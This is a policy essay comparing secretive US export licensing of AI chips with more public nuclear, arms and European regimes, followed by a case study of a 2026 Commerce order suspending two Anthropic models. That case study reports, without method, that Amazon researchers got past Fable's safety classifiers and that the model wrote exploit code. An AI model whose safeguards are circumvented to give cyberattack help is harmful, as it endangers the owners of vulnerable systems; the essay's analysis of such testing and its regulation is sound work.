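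A separate agency would take years to build, and it would still need BIS's knowledge of chips and buyers. Formal independence would not guarantee fairness either. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners.

Defenders of secrecy can point out that the NRC also restricts who may see some unclassified information. This "safeguards information" includes details of how nuclear plants protect themselves against theft and sabotage, such as guard procedures and the location of vital equipment. It would be very useful to a terrorist, just as details of how an AI developer protects its weights would be to a thief. Defenders can argue that if the standard example of a transparent safety regulator needs such secrecy, transparency can't be essential to safety.

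But nuclear secrecy is much narrower than ECRA's. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC restrict this information only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage much more likely, and it requires the NRC to use the minimum restrictions necessary. ECRA's clause requires no showing of harm. The plant's operator also knows what it must do, because the NRC publishes its general security rules and gives the operator the confidential details. People with a stake in a licensing case can ask for a hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, they may see protected information if they need it and pass a background check.

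The reply only partly answers the objection. People who live near a nuclear plant can't check whether its guards could stop an attack, so they have to trust the NRC's judgment. An AI regulator would need a similar exception for security details. But the exception covers only facts that would help an attacker, and the regulator could often publish the tests an applicant must pass, or the reasons it failed, without revealing any.

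Technology might reduce the need for secrecy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes "information barriers" from nuclear arms control, which confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without revealing its design. Future chips might similarly show a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules. That would help a developer prove compliance without giving up its secrets. It wouldn't help a developer that failed, because the chip would report the failure without explaining it, like a BIS denial that gives no reasons.

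### What the proposals for licensing compute provide

Most proposals for regulating AI through computing power ("compute") focus more on what governments can measure and control than on how an applicant could challenge a decision. Sastry and colleagues survey the field and suggest safeguards. Belfield, who also worked on that survey, proposes an international AI agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow its standards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that could stop training runs above a set size.

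| Proposal | Criteria | Reasons for a refusal | Review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Rules made after public notice and comment | Not among the listed safeguards | Courts |
| Belfield | Shared international safety standards | Not specified | States can reassess a country that later complies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Thresholds, control lists and classes of buyer | Not part of the licensing scheme | Not part of the licensing scheme |

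Sastry and colleagues come closest to proposing the full set of protections. They want limits, in statute if possible, on what regulators can control and what information they can demand. They also want inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. They don't mention reasons, but court review would probably lead agencies to give them, because judges can't easily assess an unexplained decision. Their list of procedural safeguards is explicitly for domestic regulation, so it leaves open what protections a refused buyer in an allied country would get. They also warn that the safeguards must leave regulators some flexibility, because the technology changes quickly.

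In the process Belfield describes for domestic developers, a company might submit a structured argument that its training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and receive feedback from outside assessors. If the finished model did badly in tests, the regulator could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. A developer that gets such a request knows roughly what went wrong, even without a formal statement of reasons.

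Belfield's international scheme offers less. A country could import large quantities of advanced chips only if others "determined" that it complied with the agency's standards. Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between countries that get chips and those that don't, and he expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access. A country that later complied could ask to be reassessed. That helps a government that accepts the decision and knows what to fix, but Belfield describes no way to contest a decision that is wrong.

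Published criteria, reasons and independent review matter most in the scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues, because it could apply to chips that buyers already own. In one version, a chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until an authority renews its licence. The authority could refuse because of current risk levels, the owner's legal status or the owner's failure to follow safety rules. The paper proposes open-source designs for the hardware that enforces these limits, so that every party can check it, but it proposes no similar way to check licensing decisions. Governments would also share information about licences they had denied. If one country mistakenly refused a university laboratory, others might treat the refusal as a warning and repeat the mistake, and the laboratory would have no obvious way to correct the error.

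A pause needs less explanation than ordinary licensing in one respect. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, the published limit is the reason for refusing a larger run. Al Ramiah and colleagues insist on clear rules, since otherwise inspectors would have "no way to know what counts as noncompliance". But under their scheme, officials also sort buyers into classes and judge what they intend to do with the chips. A numerical limit can't explain those decisions, and they are easy to get wrong.

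## The case for adapting export licensing, and the systems that already publish more

A middle position between defending confidentiality and creating a separate regulator is that Congress and BIS chose secrecy, and could narrow it while keeping the control list, the officers who know the chip trade and the review by other agencies. People on both sides tend to assume instead that secrecy comes with export licensing. The appeal of the middle position is largely practical, because BIS already has the staff and the legal powers.

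The best evidence for adapting export licensing is that other governments, and other parts of the American government, license dangerous goods and publish much more about it. Nuclear export licensing is the closest model.

### A public file for each nuclear export

The NRC, which regulates reactor safety at home, also licenses exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and related materials under Part 110 of its regulations. Low-risk exports can leave under a general licence, which needs no application. Other exports need a specific licence, and NRC's *§ 110.70 Public notice of receipt of an application* requires the agency to post every application for one on its website. The agency also publishes the larger applications in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. These include applications to export a reactor, 10,000 kilograms of heavy water for nuclear use, or five "effective kilograms"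 of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Even very minor business gets a notice. The NRC (2026) published one about UniTech Services Group, which wanted to change its name and needed consent for a change of control over its export licence.

The public then has 30 days to comment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules. The NRC gives the applicant a copy of the comments and, if appropriate, a chance to respond. Anyone may also ask for a hearing, but NRC's *§ 110.82 Hearing request or intervention petition* requires them to set out the issues and explain why a hearing would be in the public interest. Two commissioners' votes are enough to order a hearing, which is a minority when all five seats are filled. If the commissioners refuse, they must give reasons, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.110.84 Commission action on a hearing request or intervention petition*. They seldom grant hearings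 on exports, and a hearing may consist only of written comments.

The file itself is probably more useful than the right to ask for a hearing. The edition of the rules from the Government Publishing Office, GPO (2013), lists what the NRC makes public for each specific licence, including:

- the application, and the NRC's correspondence with the applicant
- the State Department's letter giving the executive branch's views
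- letters from foreign governments and international organisations
- a statement of the NRC staff's conclusions
- the record and decision of any hearing
- the licence and later amendments

An outsider can therefore see what the exporter asked for, what the rest of the government thought, what the staff concluded and what the licence allows. BIS treats nearly all the equivalent information as confidential.

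The list covers documents "unless exempt from disclosure" under the NRC's freedom-of-information rules, which protect trade secrets and classified material (GPO 2012, the preceding year's edition). The NRC can put such details in a protected annex and publish the rest. Part 110 has separate procedures for using classified evidence at a hearing.

The NRC also decides by published criteria, most of which come from the Atomic Energy Act. For reactors and fuel, they include international inspection of the exported material, a promise not to use it in explosives, adequate physical security, and American consent before it moves to a third country. The State Department must also tell the NRC that the executive branch does not consider the export "inimical" to US security. If the NRC cannot make the findings the Act requires, it must issue a public decision with its reasons and any dissents, and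 send the case to the President.

In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against shipping fuel to India's reactors at Tarapur, because India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and would not allow inspections at all of its nuclear facilities. President Carter authorised the shipments anyway by executive order, mainly to protect relations with India, and the Senate let his decision stand by two votes. He had to overrule the commission openly, but he kept the final say, so publicity did not remove the room for diplomacy in this case, as defenders of secrecy worry it will.

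The nuclear criteria are easier to publish than criteria for chips would be. Whether a country accepts international inspections is public record, and a company can't quickly restructure itself to pass that test. A chip licence depends much more on who will rent the computers, which is closer to the vague judgement about what is "inimical" to US security. The NRC mostly takes that judgement from the State Department, whose letter may give little of the reasoning. So Part 110 is strong evidence that a government can publish applications, findings and licences, but weaker evidence that it can publish a useful test of a buyer's intentions.

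Part 110 may also be changing. A copy on CustomsMobile, checked in February 2026, still had the rules on notices and public documents. But a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a final rule called "Revisions to Export Requirement" with no comment stage. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave its publication date as 27 August 2026. The NRC already made it easier for companies to keep business information private in November 2025, when it dropped the requirement that they show substantial competitive harm. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) pointed out that the NRC did so without asking for public comment.

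### A quieter procedure for nuclear know-how

The Department of Energy instead controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, such as reactor designs or engineering help, under Part 810 of its regulations. It allows some of these exports in advance through a general authorisation, and the rest need specific authorisation.

Part 810 does have published criteria. eCFR's *§ 810.9 Grant of specific authorization* lists ten factors for the Energy Secretary to consider, including whether the receiving country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, whether it complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whether it could get similar technology elsewhere. The tenth is any other factor that may bear on American political, economic, competitiveness or security interests, so an applicant that does well on the first nine still can't be sure of approval.

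Part 810 gives the public much less than Part 110 does. The section does not provide for public notice of the application, comments or a hearing. About 30 days after the Secretary grants an authorisation, the department "may" give a copy of the determination to anyone who asks at its reading room. It withholds the copy if the applicant shows that disclosure would substantially harm the applicant's competitive position. The provision covers only grants, so a refusal leaves no public document.

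In March 2019 Reuters reported that the department had approved six authorisations for companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia. The department had kept them out of the reading room at the companies' request, and members of Congress complained that they had not known about them. When applicants can request secrecy after approval, the public is likely to learn least about the most controversial cases.

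Both procedures rest on the Atomic Energy Act, and both deal with foreign buyers, commercial competitors and the spread of nuclear weapons. Yet one produces a public file, while the other provides, at best, a copy on request. This is good evidence that secrecy is a choice. The difference is partly justified, because an application to share a reactor design may have to describe the design, while an application to ship fuel mostly gives quantities and a destination. By that reasoning, applications to export chips should be treated like those for fuel. An application to release AI model weights or source code would be more like a Part 810 case, and the regulator would have to redact more of it.

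### Arms sales, and the figures that Britain and the EU publish

American arms sales are a useful comparison because Congress requires publicity before a large sale goes ahead. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive branch must notify Congress of proposed sales above certain values, and the Federal Register publishes the unclassified text of these notifications. In 2025, for most countries, the threshold for major equipment was $14 million and the government had to wait 30 days before proceeding. The notification requirement covers government sales and large sales that companies make under a State Department licence.

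Britain and the European Union publish less about individual cases and more about the whole caseload, including civilian goods with military uses.

| System | What the public gets | When | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sales | Country, equipment, quantity, estimated value and a short justification | Before the sale, above a value threshold | Refusals, smaller sales, and details whose release would clearly harm US security |
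| Britain | Eight licensing criteria; licences issued, refused and revoked by destination, with types of goods and values | Criteria in advance; figures every quarter, some months in arrears | Names of exporters and buyers, and the reasoning in each case |
| European Union | Number and value of authorisations by type of item and destination; refusals | Once a year, on data that are often more than a year old | Names, commercial details and protected security information |

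Arms sale notices can be surprisingly detailed. In January 2020, before Singapore had signed a contract, the Defense Department publicly announced that the country wanted to buy up to 12 F-35B fighters, with spare engines, electronic-warfare systems and training, for an estimated $2.75 billion. If data centres in Singapore order American chips, the licensing agency normally discloses nothing to the public.

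Arms notices are much weaker at giving reasons. They tend to repeat the same few sentences, such as that a sale will not alter the military balance in the region. They also cover only sales that the executive branch wants to make, so they do not explain why a country was turned down. Bills such as the AI Overwatch Act would also require advance notice to Congress for some chip sales, and those notices would probably have the same weakness.

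Britain publishes some of what the arms notices leave out. Its Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, last revised in December 2021, cover both arms and dual-use goods. The criterion on diversion requires officials to consider, among other things, how well the recipient country enforces its own export controls and whether the buyer could reverse-engineer the goods. Ministers still decide case by case, but officials have to connect a refusal to one of the criteria. A refused exporter gets reasons and has 28 days to appeal to an official who took no part in the decision. The government's annual report shows how often each criterion led to a refusal. Campaigners have also relied on the published criteria in court, partly in closed hearings.

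Of these reports, the EU's gives the least information about individual decisions. Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use exports, leaves licensing to the member states and requires the European Commission to publish combined figures each year. It calls for more detail on surveillance technology, including how many applications each member state received and what it decided. Before a government licenses a deal that another member state has refused within the past three years, it must consult that state and, if it goes ahead, explain its decision confidentially to the other member states.

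British and European practice therefore shows that a licensing agency can publish totals and general criteria for thousands of cases without visible damage to its controls, but not that it can safely publish individual files. BIS has published yearly licensing figures by country, so British-style statistics would be a small step for it. For the most advanced chips, those statistics would have the same weakness as Quayle's proposal, since a single large approval for Singapore could reveal the seller and perhaps the buyer.

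### Ten thousand chips for a data centre in Singapore

Suppose a Singaporean company with no American parent wants to buy 10,000 H200s for a data centre. The chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 158 million.

Since November 2026, the seller has needed a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Southeast Asia attracted BIS's attention because demand for the best chips shifted from China, where companies could not legally buy them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies could rent time on them. If the data centre had an American parent, the seller could ship without a licence and send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, the product and the quantity. The confidentiality clause covers those reports too.

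According to National Law Review, BIS has said that when it reviews an application like this one, it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective Singapore's export controls are, and how well Singapore works with BIS on enforcement. The buyer can do nothing about the last two, but it can control its list of customers. The rule's separate threshold for computing provided to companies headquartered in China, 12 million TPP, is less than 8 percent of this data centre's capacity. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that computing for a customer elsewhere counts if that customer trains models for a Chinese user. If a data centre won't give enough information about its customers, that is a "red flag" the seller must resolve before it ships anything.

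So the buyer has to disclose a great deal. What it and the public would get back depends on the procedure.

| Step | BIS practice | A procedure like the nuclear one |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The public learns nothing. The buyer knows what it gave the seller. | A website notice names the seller, buyer, quantity and use. The buyer can check the description. |
| Agency review | The public learns nothing. The buyer hears what the seller passes on. | The public can comment for 30 days. Both can read the other agencies' views, with protected parts removed. |
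| Disagreement | The agencies argue in confidential committees. | Anyone can request a hearing and read the reasons if the agency refuses one. |
| Approval | The seller gets the licence and passes its conditions to the buyer. | The licence and staff conclusions are public, without prices and security details. |
| Refusal | The seller gets an account of the reason. The buyer depends on the seller, and the public learns nothing. | The agency publishes a decision with its reasons and puts protected evidence in an annex. |
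| Later changes | The public learns of them only if a company or Congress discloses them. | Amendments and withdrawals go on the website. |

The difference would matter most if BIS had made a mistake. For example, BIS might refuse the licence because it believes that the data centre's biggest customer belongs to a Chinese cloud company, when the Chinese company sold its stake a year earlier. The seller might tell the buyer only that BIS saw a risk of diversion, and the buyer might then improve its physical security, which was not BIS's concern. If the buyer had read the staff's conclusions, it could send the share register instead. If BIS's belief came from an informant, BIS would have to withhold some of the explanation, but it could often still tell the buyer that the concern was the ownership of a customer.

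Publication would also have disadvantages for the parties. Rival data-centre operators would learn of a large order before the chips arrived, and might use the comment period to obstruct it. Chinese companies would find out where new capacity was being built. Publication might also reveal that US officials considered Singapore's export controls weak, which would embarrass its government. Public comments would add little delay if the public's 30 days ran alongside the reviewing agencies' 30 days, but a hearing would add weeks or months.

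### What BIS could change, and what needs Congress

Some of these changes need only a decision by the Commerce Secretary or BIS. Others would have to go into the EAR, and the most important ones need an amendment to ECRA.

| Change | Legal instrument |
|---|---|
| Quarterly figures on chip licences approved, reduced, returned and refused, by destination | Practice |
| Prompt publication of BIS's legal interpretations | Practice |
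| Reasons to the exporter for conditions and reduced quantities | Practice, or regulation to make it a duty |
| Criteria for the final decision as well as for the review policy | Regulation |
| A deadline for replacing an "is informed" letter with a public rule, or withdrawing it | Regulation |
| Appeals inside Commerce to officials who took no part in the case | Regulation |
| A public notice and file for every large application | Statute |
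| A confidentiality clause that applies only where disclosure would cause harm | Statute |
| An outside reviewer, or a court, that can overturn BIS | Statute |

The quarterly figures are probably the easiest change, because they would extend what BIS already does. To release anything more specific, the Secretary would have to use ECRA's exception for releases in the national interest. The wording leaves it unclear whether the Secretary could make one standing decision for a class of cases, such as all approvals above a certain size, or would have to consider each release separately. A public notice of every large application would only be possible if the exception allows standing decisions. An exporter might challenge that reading, so a statute would be safer.

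The November 2026 rule shows why publishing interpretations matters. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A rule of October 2023 then restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took this to cover chips that a Chinese company would own, but not chips it would rent time on. BIS now takes the position that renting was covered from 2023 onwards, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes. If BIS had held that view in 2023, it could have published a page of guidance, and data centres would have known to stop or apply for a licence. BIS has published anonymised advisory opinions for years, so it could have done this without revealing anyone's business.

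BIS could go further through regulation. The January 2026 rule on chips for China shows that it can write detailed conditions into the EAR without waiting for Congress, and it could also specify what else an applicant that meets those conditions must show. For the Singaporean buyer, BIS might say that it will normally approve a data centre that identifies the ultimate owner of every large customer, keeps Chinese use below the limit and lets an auditor check. BIS would keep the power to refuse for other reasons, as the Energy Secretary does under Part 810, but it would have to say when it was using that power.

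The next set of officials can undo a regulation. BIS created a route for approving data centres in advance from 2 October 2024. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how BIS split this route in January 2025 into two programmes, one for companies that wanted to build around the world and one for single countries. In November 2026 it abolished both. A company that had spent a year preparing to qualify would have been better off waiting. Transparency rules made by regulation could disappear just as fast, quite possibly when an administration had an embarrassing decision to hide.

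A statute would last longer, and it could also change who decides. The NRC is a commission with members from both parties and its own staff. BIS answers to the Commerce Secretary, and other parts of the administration can tell it what to write, as happened with the November rule. A public file would let outsiders see a bad decision, but BIS would still be judging its own work. Supporters of the middle position who want independent review therefore need Congress almost as much as supporters of a new agency do. But they would be asking for only a few amendments to an existing law, which is an advantage if Congress has little time for AI legislation or little interest in it.

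### The objection from volume

BIS handles far more applications than the NRC, probably several hundred times as many. The GAO's figure for fiscal year 2023 is 37,943 applications, or about 150 every working day and 174 a year for each position in the licensing branch. The NRC probably receives around a hundred export and import applications a year, though the number varies and the agency's notices don't give a total. Preparing a public file for every BIS case, with redactions and a statement of conclusions, would overwhelm the agency. Most of the files would go unread, and exporters of ordinary machine tools and chemicals would wait longer for licenses.

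The reply is that only large or novel cases need the full procedure. The nuclear system already works this way, with general licences for the lowest tier, website notices for the next, and Federal Register notices for the largest shipments. Chip rules have drawn similar lines. The January 2025 rule, which BIS has now abandoned, would have let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s. If Congress required a public file only above that level, the Singaporean order, at almost six times the limit, would need one, but a university buying a few dozen chips would not.

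BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year for China and Macau. The five countries added in November will bring more, but there is no good public estimate of how many. Even so, the number of large chip cases is likely to be in the hundreds rather than the tens of thousands, which is much closer to the NRC's caseload than to BIS's.

Companies would try to stay under a threshold by splitting their orders. The abandoned exemption addressed this by counting everything a buyer received from all sellers in a calendar year. The November rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work. A similar rule for public files would need both methods, plus a check on common ownership so that a buyer couldn't stay under the threshold by ordering through several subsidiaries.

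Approving a data centre in advance would reduce the number further. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes the 2024 programme as a way for sellers to ship under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences. BIS could hold one public proceeding on the data centre's owners, customers and security, and then let it buy from several suppliers over some years. The general version of the programme still exists, and BIS already publishes its approved foreign companies in the EAR, with the items they may receive and where they may receive them.

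Novel cases are harder to define than large ones. The first sale of a new generation of chips would surely count, and so would a requirement BIS imposes by letter using a test not in the published rules, as it did with the H20. BIS would have an incentive to call awkward cases routine, so someone else should be able to ask for the full procedure. One way is the nuclear rule that lets two commissioners order a hearing. BIS has no commissioners, but any of the reviewing agencies could have that power.

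A size limit also does nothing for a small buyer that BIS has wrongly refused. A university laboratory that can't get 50 chips may lose more, relative to its size, than a cloud company that can't get 10,000. The laboratory needs a short explanation and someone other than the original licensing officer to read its reply, as British exporters already get, but not a hearing or a notice in the Federal Register. BIS could manage that for refusals of any size, since it would not have to do it for approvals.

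## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Until June 2026, BIS had aimed its AI controls almost entirely at chips. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later. National Law Review (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

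The episode is the closest export licensing has come to being tested as a domestic safety regime. Officials feared that people would misuse a dangerous product, and the American company that made it still had it after the government intervened.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic first offered Mythos in April to a limited set of technology and security companies, which could use it to look for flaws in their own software. It said the model could do great damage if misused. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with tasks such as hacking.

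A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had made sure the voluntary scheme avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that the government had not objected.

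On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Jassy also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

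The two sides give different accounts of the Friday. In POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as "a last resort". Officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but would not promise to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic said the administration had not begged, and had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

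Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. By about 10 pm, users had lost access.

### What the letter required

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. According to its report in Business Standard, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covered both a customer in Canada and a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

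Early commentators had to guess at the legal authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter leaked, pointed to BIS's power to act against weapons of mass destruction. The fullest account based on the letter itself is Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which lists two different grounds:

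- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

HEAL Security and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, give the same two grounds. So the military-intelligence ground is almost certainly the right one.

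Press accounts also disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a story carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he had warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion. Both are probably right, because "unacceptable risk" is the regulation's phrase and Lutnick could repeat it without saying what he thought might happen or why. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

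Anthropic and everyone else had to choose among several explanations, each of which called for a different remedy. If the problem was the jailbreak of Fable, Anthropic needed a better classifier. But Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. In that case, Anthropic needed to screen its partners, and a new classifier for Fable would not help. Chinese access also fits the military-intelligence ground much better than a jailbreak of a consumer product does. Yet an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). People familiar with the government's thinking gave a third explanation, that Anthropic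 had not taken the matter seriously enough, which no change to the model could fix.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Customers use Fable by sending questions over the internet to a data centre and getting answers back. The model stays in the data centre. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether that exchange counts as an export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous material the model can produce, and any use of the model at all. The weights are the easiest case, because someone who copies them has the technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein adds that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

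The more inventive argument, about dangerous material, relies on the EAR's definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. If a model's answer told someone how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be technology, and sending it abroad would be an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues, however, that Lutnick controlled the models, not their answers. The essay and Mayer Brown both point out that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

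So the order has to rest on the third and broadest theory, that using the model is enough. For a foreign national inside the United States, the EAR require a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable customer does not see the weights or the source code.

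Commerce's best reply would rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce the model's abilities, answering questions gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The EAR do not treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work out some of the source code from it.

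The comparison is useful but not conclusive, since distillation copies what a model can do, which is what the government fears, without needing the code. But distillation takes a great many questions, so it would support limits on bulk use or suspicious accounts much better than a ban that stops a lawyer in Toronto from asking about a contract.

BIS's past advice is harder for the government to explain. Its opinions that cloud computing fell outside the EAR were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter, and many companies had relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable, but the bill is not strong evidence for it, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts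 about powers an agency may already have.

The order's geographical reach is also a problem, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might use a front company in Canada, but the agency could equally use an American one, which the order would not have covered. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

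Export law also has an exception for published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly invoke. The exception seems a weak argument for a hosted model, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable without giving anyone a copy. The alternatives to export law are not obviously better for the government. American sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and an AI's written answers might qualify.

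Rozenshtein thought the authority "facially plausible" before the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, found it novel and uncertain. The authority looks strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for customers, who made up nearly all of those affected. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute. It is also unclear whether a court could hear the claim.

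### The dispute over the flaw

The government's case begins with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had offered Fable as safe because of its safeguards. If a trusted partner showed that someone could get past those safeguards, officials had good reason to fear that the public might soon have something close to Mythos. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

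*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice in that situation, since the government can argue about the technical merits afterwards. A mistaken suspension would deprive customers of a product for a few weeks, but if officials were right, waiting for certainty could let attackers do damage that nobody could undo.

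The government also had a sound reason to keep the details from the public. Security researchers normally keep a flaw private until the maker has fixed it, because attackers could use a published description to find it. Switching Fable off reduced this danger, but the same method might have worked on other companies' models. This doesn't justify keeping the details from Anthropic, which couldn't fix a flaw that nobody had properly described to it.

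Anthropic replied in a statement on 12 June that the flaw was narrow. It said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said nobody had found a "universal" method that opened up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

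It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

By 30 June, Anthropic had tested the claim more thoroughly. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could already get from a Chinese company.

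Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Its first statement omitted that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this in its later account, though it said every other model it tested could do the same. More than 80 outside security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

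Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This directly contradicts Anthropic's account, and a technical test could settle the dispute. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic chose to publish most of it. Outsiders cannot know whether the National Security Agency saw something worse.

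The argument from speed is convincing for the Friday evening but much less so for the following two weeks. Even an emergency order can include some reasons. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it explained in its emergency order that wreckage and satellite data pointed to similarities between two crashes. An order about an AI model would have to leave out anything that helped attackers, but Lutnick could have told Anthropic which safeguard had failed and what the government's own tests had found.

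### From a list of approved organisations to full release

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, citing "significant progress" and removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not Fable, for organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

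The 12 June requirement applied to foreign persons, so Anthropic could in principle have served an American company whose staff were all citizens. After 26 June, access depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. Anthropic restored Mythos only to organisations the government had approved, including their foreign staff, so Americans who worked elsewhere could not use it.

Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". That suggests a criterion, but it does not explain why one electricity company or bank would get access before another. The choice matters to competitors, since a company with Mythos can find and repair weaknesses in its software that a rival without it might miss. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick called the group "trusted partners"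 and kept the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners the same day. It had delayed a full launch at the government's request, though it was not reported to have received an order.

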